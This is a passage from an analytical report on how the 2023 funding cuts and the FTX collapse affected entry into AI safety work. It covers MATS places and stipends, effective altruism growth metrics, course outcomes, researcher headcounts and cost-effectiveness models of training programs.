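For summer 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists $1,008,127, or about $33,000 per scholar. Adding the LTFF's $316,000 grant from that June raises the amount per scholar to about $43,000. In summer 2023, MATS also had money from SFF's Speculation Grantors, who are individual grantmakers. Rocket and colleagues wrote that the program could not have run without the Speculation Grantors and Open Philanthropy, but did not say how much the Speculation Grantors gave. Open Philanthropy's share clearly fell,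 but MATS's whole budget may have fallen by much less.

### How MATS shared out places

Each mentor told MATS the maximum number of scholars they would take. MATS could not afford to fill all those places in summer 2023, so its leaders decided where one more scholar would do the most good. They might give an experienced mentor four scholars before giving a less experienced mentor one, but they might also prefer a new mentor's first scholar to an experienced mentor's eighth.

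This method spread the shortage across mentors. MATS turned away only about two people who had offered to mentor that summer, so the lack of money mostly meant fewer scholars per mentor. The shortage affected applicants unevenly because they applied to particular mentors, whose acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31 percent. Some of this variation came from the mentors' own standards, as the mentor who accepted no one had found no applicant good enough.

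Funders also influenced which kinds of research got new recruits. When a reader worried that MATS favored projects with quick, measurable results over more speculative ones, MATS replied that its choice of mentors depended partly on its funders' preferences. It largely agreed with those preferences but wanted more funders to support more speculative work. The choice of mentors could also affect the number of places, because funders gave more when they were enthusiastic about the mentors.

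MATS saved little money for later cohorts. It thought the applicants it narrowly rejected were generally talented, and preferred to fund another scholar now. A smaller grant would therefore tend to shrink the next cohort.

### Whether money or mentor time was the limit

Rocket and colleagues wrote that a shortage of money limited the number of MATS scholars in summer 2023. In the same report, they wrote that the program was "principally bottlenecked on mentor time". Both statements can be true, though they seem to conflict.

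Suppose three mentors offer to take eight, four and two scholars, but MATS can afford only ten places. Four places go unfilled for lack of money. If a donor pays for those four, the program can't grow further without more mentor time, however much money it has. The limits can also differ between mentors, since one may have as many scholars as they want while another has room for more.

The statement about mentor time was partly a general principle. MATS supported it by quoting an earlier account of its strategy, which explained why the program would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The winter report repeated the quotation, but its own version of the statement included scholar funding as well as mentor time.

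The evidence that money was the immediate limit is strongest for winter 2023–24. MATS wrote that it could not admit as many scholars as its chosen mentors wanted. In its call for applications, it said it was short of money and asked for donations to support more scholars. MATS had a reason to emphasize the shortage because it was seeking donations, but its decision about stipends is harder to dismiss.

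MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 and estimated that this let it accept about 18 more scholars, which implies that funding, not just mentor time, limited the size of the cohort. By that estimate, the cohort would have had about 45 scholars at the old rate, a quarter fewer than in the summer. Lower pay therefore kept the number of places steady.

The estimate is roughly right if the stipend budget was fixed. The money that pays 63 people $30 an hour would pay about 47 people $40 an hour, a difference of 16. This assumes MATS could provide housing and desks for the extra scholars without drawing on the stipend budget, which is plausible because AI Safety Support paid the stipends and had its own grants.

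MATS chose the new rate after asking alumni the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35 percent would have come for free. The new stipend, $4,800 a month, would have satisfied 85 percent. MATS acknowledged that the survey could not include people who had stayed away because the pay was too low, and said it had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off. A full-time scholar's total stipend for the research phase fell only slightly, from $12,800 in the summer to about $12,000 in the winter, because the winter program lasted ten weeks instead of eight.

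The shortage also had smaller effects. MATS could afford coding tests for only 20 to 32 percent of each mentor's applicants. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who chose his scholars after a month of training, had 15 trainees who went without a stipend for lack of money.

Mentor time was also scarce. Ninety-five percent of mentors said that adding another scholar that winter would have taken time from their own projects, but they still wanted more scholars than MATS could fund. The lack of mentors was a more serious obstacle in AI governance, and more money for stipends would not have solved it. MATS approached seven possible governance mentors for summer 2023, and only one was interested.

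This had changed by spring 2024, when MATS said in the discussion of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that money was not limiting its summer plans. The next cohort had about 90 scholars, over 40 percent more than the previous one. A lack of money may have kept earlier cohorts smaller, but the number of mentors also roughly doubled, so the growth could be due to either or both.

The number of mentors is a poor measure of mentor time. Nanda had ten scholars in winter 2023–24, far more than most mentors. MATS had four scholars per mentor in summer 2023 but planned for 1.2 in summer 2026, partly because several mentors might share one project. Over that period, the number of mentors increased almost sevenfold while the number of places doubled.

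Determining whether funded places or mentor time was the limit in 2023 would require knowing the maximum number of scholars each mentor offered to take, how many each received, and how many more applicants each would have accepted. Mentors with unused capacity and acceptable applicants were short of funded places, while those already full were short of time. MATS collected the maximums, but its two reports do not list them.

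MATS has since published part of this information for a later cohort. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that mentors ranked 189 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The waiting list gives some idea of how many more people mentors might have taken, but it doesn't show whether mentors lacked time or funded places.

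A rejected applicant might still have worked on AI safety. Half of the summer 2023 MATS scholars said they might have done independent research without the program, and 41 percent said they might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Of the 17 who also compared MATS with what they would have done instead, nine thought their time would have been somewhat less useful and eight thought much less, though people who have just enjoyed a program may overrate it.

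### The extension phase and outside grants

After the research phase, MATS scholars could apply to continue their projects for four months. Most of the work was unfinished at that point, and scholars often produced their first publication during the extension. In summer 2023, 33 of the 60 scholars applied and MATS accepted 25. Sixteen of them went to London, two stayed in Berkeley and seven worked remotely.

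MATS looked at mentors' recommendations, grades on a written research plan, and whether the scholar had already found outside funding, usually from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. It treated an outside grant as an independent judgment of the research, which made sense when funders could support most good applicants. The LTFF had raised its bar and was delaying grants that summer, however, so a scholar without one might just have applied at a bad time. The funding shortage could therefore leave a scholar without a salary and also weaken their application to MATS.

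How often this happened is unknown. MATS did not say how many of the eight rejected applicants lacked a grant, or why the other 27 scholars never applied. Some may have had jobs or degrees to return to, and others may have expected no funding. The acceptance rate gives little sign of a crisis, since it fell only from 76 percent in 2023 to 72 percent the next spring, when MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants.

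Funding was one of the few obstacles to a career in AI safety that more scholars reported at the end of the winter 2023–24 program than at the start. A larger share, over 60 percent, named their publication record, which the extension was meant to improve.

MATS followed up with the spring 2024 group about five months after their extension ended, and 18 of the 36 replied. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, and four others did some work related to it. Three had no job or other paid position. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. It attributed the unemployment partly to shortcomings in its own career support and partly to a shortage of jobs in the field, which more training places could not have fixed.

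The longer-term results look better. In 2026 MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. That figure includes people who did not do an extension, and these alumni had more time to find work.

MATS now arranges funding for scholars accepted into its extension, so they no longer have to persuade a separate funder while finishing a research project. It provides $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 for computing. The extension lasts at least six months and accepts about 80 percent of applicants. Open Philanthropy had already paid for some of this support directly. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* lists $709,567 in October 2024 for up to ten mentors and scholars.

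### Other training programs

MATS was unusually well placed to keep running when funders raised their standards, because it had well-known mentors and a major funder that kept supporting it. Its record therefore doesn't represent every program. AI Safety Camp, which relied on less established research leads, lost funding for its organizers' salaries in the same year.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches the machine learning engineering that safety research requires. Open Philanthropy supported it in November 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)* lists another grant, of $318,272, in July 2024. Six months later ARENA received about $1.04 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. The grants show growing support, but they don't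 show how many people ARENA trained or whether the larger grant had to cover a longer period.

BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals courses come before MATS in the training pipeline. MATS told applicants for winter 2023–24 that its ideal candidate would know as much as someone who had finished the alignment course. A cut to BlueDot in 2023 might therefore have reduced the number of well-prepared MATS applicants a year or two later. Open Philanthropy's grants to BlueDot in 2022 and 2025 are too far apart to show how the number of course places changed in between.

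PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields that study complex behavior, began offering each participant more. It started a longer-term research program in January 2024, and its retrospective on the 2024 fellowship describes a move to London for a three-month residency that summer. ERA, another research fellowship, moved toward policy. A commenter on MATS's winter report who worked in AI policy said that two-thirds of ERA's fellows would work on governance or technical governance.

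New places also opened during the funding squeeze. MATS's *Summer 2023* records that its leaders helped found the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) in September 2023, six months after the Lightcone Offices closed. MATS's extension scholars worked at LISA, which later housed the PIBBSS residency. Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a visiting researcher program at the same time as MATS that winter, and paid participants the same $30 an hour.

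These programs competed for some of the same people, so they may have added fewer places than their sizes suggest. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another program, and one scholar would have gone to Astra. MATS struggled to find governance mentors, partly because, it thought, ERA, RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and similar programs were already using much of the available talent. A total across programs would also count someone three times if they took a BlueDot course, trained with ARENA and then joined MATS.

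MATS kept growing. In 2026 it announced its first autumn cohort, planned for 28 September to 4 December, as part of a move from two cohorts a year to three. It also invited applications from people who wanted to start organizations or do field-building. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS is offering $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, or about $40 an hour for a 40-hour week. That is the rate it paid before the 2023 cut, though inflation has made it worth less.

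## Counts and surveys of newcomers before and after the cuts

MATS kept its number of places roughly level through 2023, but one selective program can't show how many people were entering the field. In broader counts, participation in effective altruism stalled or fell after FTX collapsed, while interest in AI safety grew quickly. The number of people working on AI safety more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, but the estimates are too rough to show what happened in 2023.

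### Effective altruism's numbers after FTX

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* provides the most negative evidence. It compiled public figures in October 2023, mostly from online dashboards kept by CEA and EA Funds, and found that most of the monthly figures began to fall or stopped rising when FTX went bankrupt.

CEA's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 to November 2022, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. The total loss was only about 1,400 out of nearly 60,000 subscribers. It was probably smaller, because Angelina Li, who looked after CEA's dashboard, found an error that had left about 600 subscribers out of the September count. Correcting for that reduces the average loss to roughly 85 a month.

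New pledges to Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities, fell about 70 percent compared with 2022. Lower interest explained only part of the drop, the largest in the compilation. Many people pledge around the new year, and the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity, had told Giving What We Can to pause its campaigns during the crisis. Luke Freeman, who led the organization, thought the comparison overstated the damage but agreed that there was some, since new pledges per day had dropped sharply in mid-November.

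CEA's online courses grew in 2022. In 2023, they generally had fewer participants than in the same months of 2022, and often far fewer.

For AI safety, the courses matter more than the pledges, because a pledge is a decision about money and someone can become an AI safety researcher without making one. The courses led some people into the field. By the end of CEA's introductory course, one participant had given notice at work to look for an AI safety job, and later became a software engineer at an AI safety organization.

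### Replies from 80,000 Hours and CEA

A member of 80,000 Hours' outreach team replied with figures showing dips in early 2023 in website visitors, new newsletter subscribers, podcast listening and applications for career advice. All had recovered by the third quarter. She thought FTX was probably one important reason for the dips, but 80,000 Hours had also spent very little on marketing at the end of 2022. The compilation's author accepted that these figures looked much better than the rest.

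They still disagreed about what counted as normal. The 80,000 Hours employee pointed out that growth had been unusually fast in late 2022, so several measures had only returned to their levels of early 2022 or 2021. The author answered that most of these measures had normally grown steadily, and that they had now stopped growing or were shrinking. Another commenter supported the author by comparing the situation to a company's share price. If the shares are flat in a year when the whole industry is up 35 percent, investors must have become more pessimistic about that company. Public concern about AI rose steeply in 2023, so an organization that recruits people to work on AI should have been growing. This argument seems right for 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI risk first, but it is weaker for a charity pledge.

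West, of CEA, said its internal estimates showed more growth than the compilation did. CEA published them soon afterwards in Li's *Estimating EA growth rates* (2023), which combined data from 14 projects and sorted the measures by how involved people were. Measures for people just starting to learn about effective altruism, such as newsletter subscriptions and website visits, were on course to grow 30 percent in 2023, after growing 73 percent in 2022. West noted that CEA had historically aimed for 30 percent.

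Li's figures for CEA's programs were fairly similar to the compilation's. She projected an 18 percent fall in participants in the introductory online course and a 44 percent fall in new pledges to Giving What We Can. Her average was higher largely because it included projects that were doing well, such as the 80,000 Hours newsletter, which was on course to grow 74 percent.

A commenter objected that Li's method of comparing yearly averages can show growth while numbers are falling. Suppose a website has 100 users in January 2022 and gains 10 a month, reaching 210 in December. It then loses 5 a month throughout 2023 and ends the year with 150. Its average rises 15 percent, from 155 users in 2022 to 177.5 in 2023, even though it shrank every month of 2023. The commenter preferred to compare the changes within each year. By that standard, 2023 looks worse than it does in her averages.

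CEA's view of its own programs later moved closer to that of the pessimists. Li and colleagues report that engagement fell moderately across most of the programs in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025. The number of people completing CEA's online courses rose from 561 to 769 that year, and the newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers by early 2026.

### Separating the cuts from FTX and ChatGPT

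None of these figures can isolate the effect of the funding cuts. FTX's bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's pause and the release of ChatGPT (on 30 November) all came in November 2022, so in a monthly series they fall on the same point.

The months on either side were unusual too. Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had raised monthly views of the effective altruism (EA) homepage from 10,000–20,000 to about 50,000 in October 2022. Views nearly doubled again in November, when many visitors presumably came to read about the FTX fraud. More EA scandals followed in early 2023, and several organizations, including CEA, reduced their outreach.

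These causes bias the comparison in different directions. The scandal and the cuts would both have reduced participation in effective altruism, so blaming the whole decline on the cuts exaggerates their effect. ChatGPT drew people toward AI safety, so the number of newcomers there could have grown even if the cuts turned some away. For example, if interest in AI would have doubled the number of newcomers and the cuts turned away a quarter of them, the field would still have gained 50 percent more newcomers than the year before.

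The compilation's author thought FTX was the dominant cause because so many measures changed at once and at the right time. Cryptocurrency prices had already fallen by about two-thirds before the bankruptcy, and American inflation had been high since 2021, so neither explains a sudden change in November. This argument works well against slow economic causes, but it doesn't distinguish between disillusionment, reduced outreach and reduced funding, which all began with the bankruptcy. The author deliberately left that question open.

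Pledges dropped within days, before any program could have spent its last 2022 grant, so the drop must have come from the scandal or the paused campaigns.

Comparing applications with places helps separate the effects of bad publicity, which should reduce applications, from those of a lack of money, which should reduce places. Li projected that the Atlas Fellowship would get 91 percent more high-quality applications in 2023 than in 2022 but take 10 percent fewer fellows. Calls with 80,000 Hours' career advisers were on course to rise only 2 percent, though its newsletter was growing much faster. MATS also had suitable applicants whom it couldn't afford to admit. These programs lacked places rather than people who wanted them. Participation in CEA's introductory course could have fallen for either reason, because Li recorded only participants, not applications.

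### Interest in AI safety in 2023

Li also collected a few measures specific to AI, which grew much faster than those for effective altruism.

| Measure | Change in 2022 | Projected change in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches for effective altruism | +186% | −21% |
| Google searches for existential risk from advanced AI | +42% | +269% |
| Wikipedia views, effective altruism | +231% | −27% |
| Wikipedia views, AI safety and existential risk from advanced AI | −9% | +213% |
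| Well-rated LessWrong posts about AI | +143% | +102% |
| Applications to the LTFF | +111% | +27% |

The first four rows measure curiosity, and the last two measure something closer to actual work. Curiosity about AI risk grew faster in 2023 than the year before, while posts and grant applications grew more slowly. This would be expected if ChatGPT had brought in a large new audience that had not yet had time to learn the subject. It could also mean that people had trouble moving from curiosity to research, the step that courses and mentoring programs are meant to help with.

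Effective altruism still attracted more than twice as many searches as AI risk, even after these changes. The projections were also rough, because Li had data up to August and often assumed the rest of the year would be similar. The LTFF eventually counted about 911 applications for 2023, only around 10 percent more than a full year at its 2022 monthly average.

### Courses and the people who took them

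The main introductory course in AI safety continued through the crisis. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* invited people to apply by 5 January 2023 for a course from February to April, with eight weeks of reading and discussion and then a four-week project. The team that had run the earlier rounds, now called BlueDot Impact, also ran this one and planned another for July.

In 2022 the alignment course received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, written after 2023, counts more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. By 2026 BlueDot Impact said it had trained more than 5,000 professionals. These totals show that the courses became much bigger, but they are cumulative, so they would not show a bad year in 2023.

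BlueDot also traced what its 342 students from 2022 did next. Its staff looked at LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and surveyed the students in January 2024. They judged that 18 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123, or 36 percent, were now doing so more or less full-time. These people would have been looking for jobs and grants when funding was scarcest, so the field was still taking in newcomers.

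It is less clear how many of them needed the course. Of the 105 who moved into the field, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered AI safety without the course. Without it, the 85 might have arrived later or less well prepared, and some might have given up.

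### How many people work on AI safety

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (two half-time workers count as one). About 300 did technical research and 100 did other work, such as policy. In September 2025 the same author updated the estimate to about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. These estimates imply average growth of 40 percent a year.

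The author searched the web for AI safety organizations, partly with an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. The results are approximate. After readers objected to the 2022 figures, the author cut the estimate for the research group Epoch from 10 to 4. In 2025 a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The list of technical organizations includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also leaves out many academics and Chinese groups.

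In a separate count, the number of researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Some of them had probably just added a newly fashionable label to work they were already doing.

Neither estimate could have shown a dip in 2023. The 2025 lists give one staff figure for each organization, and the author's yearly graph seems to use that figure for every year since the organization was founded. An organization that halved its staff in 2023 and later recovered would appear on the graph as a flat line. The two totals are also compatible with a year of no growth. If the field had stayed at 400 people until late 2023 and then grown 66 percent a year for two years, it would have reached 1,100.

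The founding dates are more useful. Counting each organization once, the lists include 11 that started in 2021, 16 in 2022, 16 in 2023 and 25 in 2024. New organizations kept appearing after FTX collapsed, but no more started in 2023 than in 2022. The figures omit at least some organizations that closed before September 2025, and older ones had more time to close.

Organizations founded in 2023 employed roughly 220 people in 2025, about a fifth of the field's staff. They included METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior, and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, which employed about 85 of the 220. Government hiring may have made up for some of the jobs that philanthropists could no longer fund. But government institutes need people with enough experience to do the work, so they don't replace student groups or introductory courses.

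AI safety seems to have kept growing in 2023. The numbers of new organizations and MATS places stayed flat, however, which suggests a pause in those parts of the field. Yearly counts of job openings would help show whether employers were hiring fewer people or couldn't find the right ones, but none of these sources includes them.

The field was still small in 2026. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Training had expanded quickly, though. According to an estimate posted on the EA Forum, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who had worked in the field a year earlier. Some will have done more than one fellowship, and many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

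### Attitudes after the scandal

Surveys give some idea of whether FTX changed people's willingness to recruit others. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports answers that 1,312 people gave in December 2022. Of these, 1,012 answered as part of the annual EA Survey, which 3,567 people completed, and 300 answered separately.

In that survey, 38 percent said they were less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism because of FTX, and 31 percent had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Only 25 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the principles of effective altruism. People who gave high priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less likely than others to distance themselves. The damage was therefore probably smaller among the people best placed to recruit for AI safety.

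Respondents remembered being about half a point more satisfied with the community before FTX collapsed, on a ten-point scale. Answers given at the time suggest a smaller drop, from an average of 7.26 in 2020 to 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse, according to *EA Survey 2022*. People who answer late tend to be less involved in effective altruism, which could explain part of the difference, but Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction fell at every level of involvement.

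A follow-up survey ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 and had 398 respondents. Average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, to 6.77. Over the previous year, 39 percent had become less engaged with effective altruism and 29 percent more engaged. People mentioned the choice of causes and the quality of leadership as reasons for dissatisfaction slightly more often than scandals. Of those who gave reasons, 16 percent named too much focus on AI or the long-term future as a very important one.

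The most common change in behavior was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, which 31 percent had done. Only 4 percent had stopped working on EA projects altogether. People who drop the name can still recruit for AI safety, for example by inviting students to a course on it.

Both surveys reached mainly people who were still involved. Anyone who had left in disgust was less likely to see the invitation. In the follow-up, respondents who came through an emailed invitation were more satisfied than those who came from elsewhere, mostly the EA Forum. The results are therefore more reliable on the mood of people who stayed than on how many left.

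Most students outside the community had not noticed FTX's collapse. The student interviews described earlier produced 13 direct mentions of FTX or Bankman-Fried, and *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports 18 including indirect ones. In a survey of the American public in February and March 2023, about 1 percent of people who knew of effective altruism mentioned FTX. Low awareness probably protected effective altruism's reputation.

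### Surveys of what influenced careers

The cuts would matter most if they fell on programs that had changed people's careers. Two surveys from before the cuts covered such career influences. One of them, Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people doing longtermist work, put CEA in the top tier of influences. About half of CEA's contribution came from its conferences.

When 80,000 Hours asked its users in 2022 what had influenced their career plans, 64 percent named the EA Forum and 44 percent named EA Global. These percentages can't be compared with the shares of credit in Open Philanthropy's survey, because a user of 80,000 Hours could name any number of influences, and a minor one counted as much as a decisive one.

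Someone who reads the Forum, attends a conference and takes a course appears three times in CEA's program figures but only once in a survey. Li therefore thought surveys were better for counting people who were already deeply involved.

Counts and surveys of newcomers are a poor way to detect the people whom a cut kept out. Suppose 100 students attend a retreat and ten of them later work on AI safety, including four who would not have done so without it. If the funder cancels the next retreat, only six people from a similar group will enter the field. Those six will say in a survey that they are doing well and did not need a retreat, but the four who took other work will not be surveyed.

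Delays make the problem worse. People who answered in 2020 were describing events from years before, and one member of an AI safety team estimated that an EA group had gotten them involved in longtermist work two to six years sooner. The effects of missing a course in 2023, like those of Atlas closing, may therefore not be visible yet.

A better study would follow the people that programs turned away as well as those they accepted. CEA could do this for the university organizers it rejected in fall 2023. BlueDot could look up online the about 108 applicants it did not offer places to in 2022, as it did for its graduates. The accepted applicants were presumably stronger on average, so the fairest comparison would be between people who narrowly got in and people who narrowly missed out.

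## Models of what the cuts cost the field

Nobody followed the people whom programs turned away in 2023, and no funder chose at random which programs to cut, so any estimate of how many researchers the field lost because of the cuts has to come from a model. Even a simple model helps to separate cuts that reduce the number of people entering the field from cuts that change which people enter.

### A simple model of one step

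At each step of the pipeline, the number of people who get in is the smallest of three numbers:

entrants = min(qualified applicants, funded places, people whom mentors or employers can take)

Many of the applicants for the next step come from the people who get in. Cutting one of the three numbers reduces entry only if that number is the smallest after the cut.

The summer 2023 MATS cohort had 461 applicants for 60 research places. Suppose, as an illustration, that a cut to outreach had removed a fifth of the applicants at random, leaving 369. MATS would still have filled all 60 places unless fewer than 75 of the original applicants were qualified. It seems unlikely that so few were, since MATS thought the people it narrowly rejected were generally talented.

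The cohort would have been slightly weaker, however. On average, the missing fifth of applicants would include 12 of the 60 people MATS would have admitted, and 12 people from further down the list would replace them. If ability follows a normal distribution and selection is perfect, the average person admitted is φ(z) ÷ p standard deviations above the average applicant, where p is the share admitted, z is the cutoff score and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. This gives about 1.63 for admitting 60 of 461 applicants and about 1.51 for admitting 60 of 369. The difference, calculated from the unrounded figures, is 0.11 standard deviations.

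Cutting a fifth of the places would have removed 12 people at once. They would have been the lowest-ranked of those admitted, but still about 1.19 standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Hypothetical change | People admitted | Average ability, in standard deviations above the average original applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1.63 |
| A random fifth of applicants lost | 60 | 1.51 |
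| The weakest fifth lost | 60 | 1.63 |
| The strongest fifth lost | 60 | 0.63 |
| A fifth of places cut | 48 | 1.74 |

### Who is missing, and how well programs select

In the table, the effect depends heavily on which applicants disappear. Losing the weakest fifth does not lower the average, while losing the strongest fifth lowers it by one standard deviation.

Cuts to travel money are unlikely to remove people at random. Suppose the 92 missing applicants were the ones who needed help with travel, and were on average half a standard deviation stronger than the rest because less determined people who lived far away had never applied. They would have won about 21 of the 60 places. Without them, the program would still report 60 participants, none of whom needed travel money, but their average strength would be 0.25 standard deviations lower, more than twice the drop in the random case.

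The normal distribution may also understate the loss. Rocket and colleagues believed that most of MATS's expected impact came from its most promising scholars. If six of the 60 scholars account for 80 percent of a cohort's value, losing a random fifth of applicants removes 1.2 of those six on average, and with them about 16 percent of the value. Cutting the places of the 12 lowest-ranked scholars removes at most about 4 percent. Under this assumption, a cut to outreach does more harm than an equal cut to places, even though the cohort stays at 60.

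That comparison holds only if MATS can recognize the six, which is doubtful. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared application data for three recent cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave. The applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings, or correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6. If selection is that imprecise, the 0.11 drop shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.07, because MATS was not reliably admitting the best applicants to begin with.

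These correlations are rough. They cover only people MATS admitted, who differ from one another less than applicants do, which tends to make selection look worse than it is. But each analysis fitted several measures to only 55 to 67 people, which tends to make selection look better than it is.

Cutting places also does more harm when selection is imprecise, because the people who lose their places are more like those who keep them. At a correlation of 0.5, the 12 people cut would be 0.60 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the 48 who stayed would be 0.87 above.

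### Effects that take years to appear

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people doing or considering longtermist work found that their median age at first contact with effective altruism or related ideas was 20, and that 27 percent were 18 or younger. The median year of first contact was 2015. The survey concentrated on people its advisers had first noticed since 2017, so it took them roughly two to four years to get noticed.

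On that timetable, a student who missed a reading group in fall 2023 would have been noticed between late 2025 and late 2027. Getting a job could take longer. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a 2026 analysis of openings at AI safety organizations, found that only 11 of 69 roles listed a minimum amount of experience, but the median among those was four years. A student who graduated in 2025 would not meet that median until 2029. Those who did a doctorate first might start work even later.

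A loss should therefore appear in fellowship applications before it appears in hiring. Researchers could ask applicants when and where they first encountered AI safety, and compare campuses that lost support in 2023 with campuses that kept it. This would be a better measure than the total number of applicants in 2025 and 2026, because public interest in AI was growing so quickly.

For example, suppose each set of campuses produced 50 fellowship applicants from students who first heard about AI safety in 2022. From students who first heard in 2023, the campuses that kept their funding produced 70 and the campuses that lost funding produced 60. Applications rose in both sets, but the campuses that lost funding produced ten fewer than if they had grown as fast as the others. That gap might exaggerate the effect of the cuts, since funders tried to keep the groups most likely to grow. If the cuts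 caused the gap, it should narrow for students who first heard after support returned.

Timing complicates the comparison. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its survey captured influences from some years better than others, partly because it favored recent entrants. A survey in 2026 would give people who first heard of the field in 2022 four years to show up in the results, but those who first heard of it in 2024 only two. A fair comparison would measure each group the same number of years after its members first heard of the field.

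### Models of student programs and AI Safety Camp

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and field-building, commissioned the most detailed published model, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). Its unit, the quality-adjusted research year, is a year of full-time work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at their most productive. The work is as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems can withstand inputs designed to fool them.

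For each participant, the model adds up the following over a 60-year period:

research years = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence converts other jobs into an equivalent number of research scientists. A professor counts as ten, while an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth. A program's benefit is the expected total with the program minus the expected total without it.

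The simplest example in the model is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and a 58-year career. The program moves them from research with no relevance to safety to adversarial robustness. With no discounting, that yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million. The full model gives these results:

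| Program | Assumed cost | Research years per $1 million before the last adjustments | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course CAIS had discontinued | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Funding one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | Not given | 35 |
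| Funding one research scientist for a year | $500,000 | Not given | 170 |

The last adjustments allow for productivity, people leaving AI and the passage of time. Most of the reduction comes from treating research as 20 percent less valuable for each year it is delayed. At that rate, research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as research done today. CAIS reasons that new research areas often grow exponentially, so early work has more influence. The student group loses the least because it includes doctoral students, who start producing research soonest. It ranks first if the discount rate is very high and ties for last if it is very low.

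The discount rate also makes delay a loss. A later headcount would include someone who entered the field two years late, but at 20 percent a year their work is worth about 36 percent less. Even if the cuts mostly delayed people, anyone who shares CAIS's view of urgency should still consider the harm substantial.

Relevance affects the results even more than the discount rate. Switching between two plausible views of which research helps could change the results by a factor of a thousand. CAIS based its inputs on surveys of practitioners and its own staff's judgment, and described most of them as first guesses. The Atlas organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs for their program. Much of the high score for directly funding a scientist comes from assuming that the scientist is ten times as able as average, and one reader could not find that assumption in the published code.

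Holton and Yagudin's (2024) assessment of AI Safety Camp for Arb Research relied less on judgment. They traced 101 participants from three earlier camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After removing people with earlier research experience in related fields, they judged that eight of the 101 (7.9 percent) had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. They settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent.

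With that share, 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the camp's cost per new researcher is between $6,000 and $60,000. The camp quoted $12,000 to $30,000, which is in the middle of that range. The budget affects the estimate more than the conversion rate does, because the budget varies fivefold and the rate only twofold.

The conversion rate could be too high, though. Four of the 24 people who answered a survey called the camp pivotal. If none of the other participants would have called it pivotal, the rate across all 249 is only 1.6 percent. At that rate, a camp with 100 participants and the tenth edition's budget of $189,000 would cost about $118,000 per new researcher.

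Holton later converted the camp's results into CAIS's unit. Assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would contribute ten research years, he got 333 research years per $1 million. He compared this with CAIS's estimate for MLSS, but it is much closer to the estimate for undergraduate stipends. The ten-year assumption is also generous, because at a 20 percent annual discount rate even an endless career that starts today adds up to only about five years. To reach ten, each new researcher would have to be more able than average or work on something more relevant than adversarial robustness.

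### The gaps in other programs' estimates

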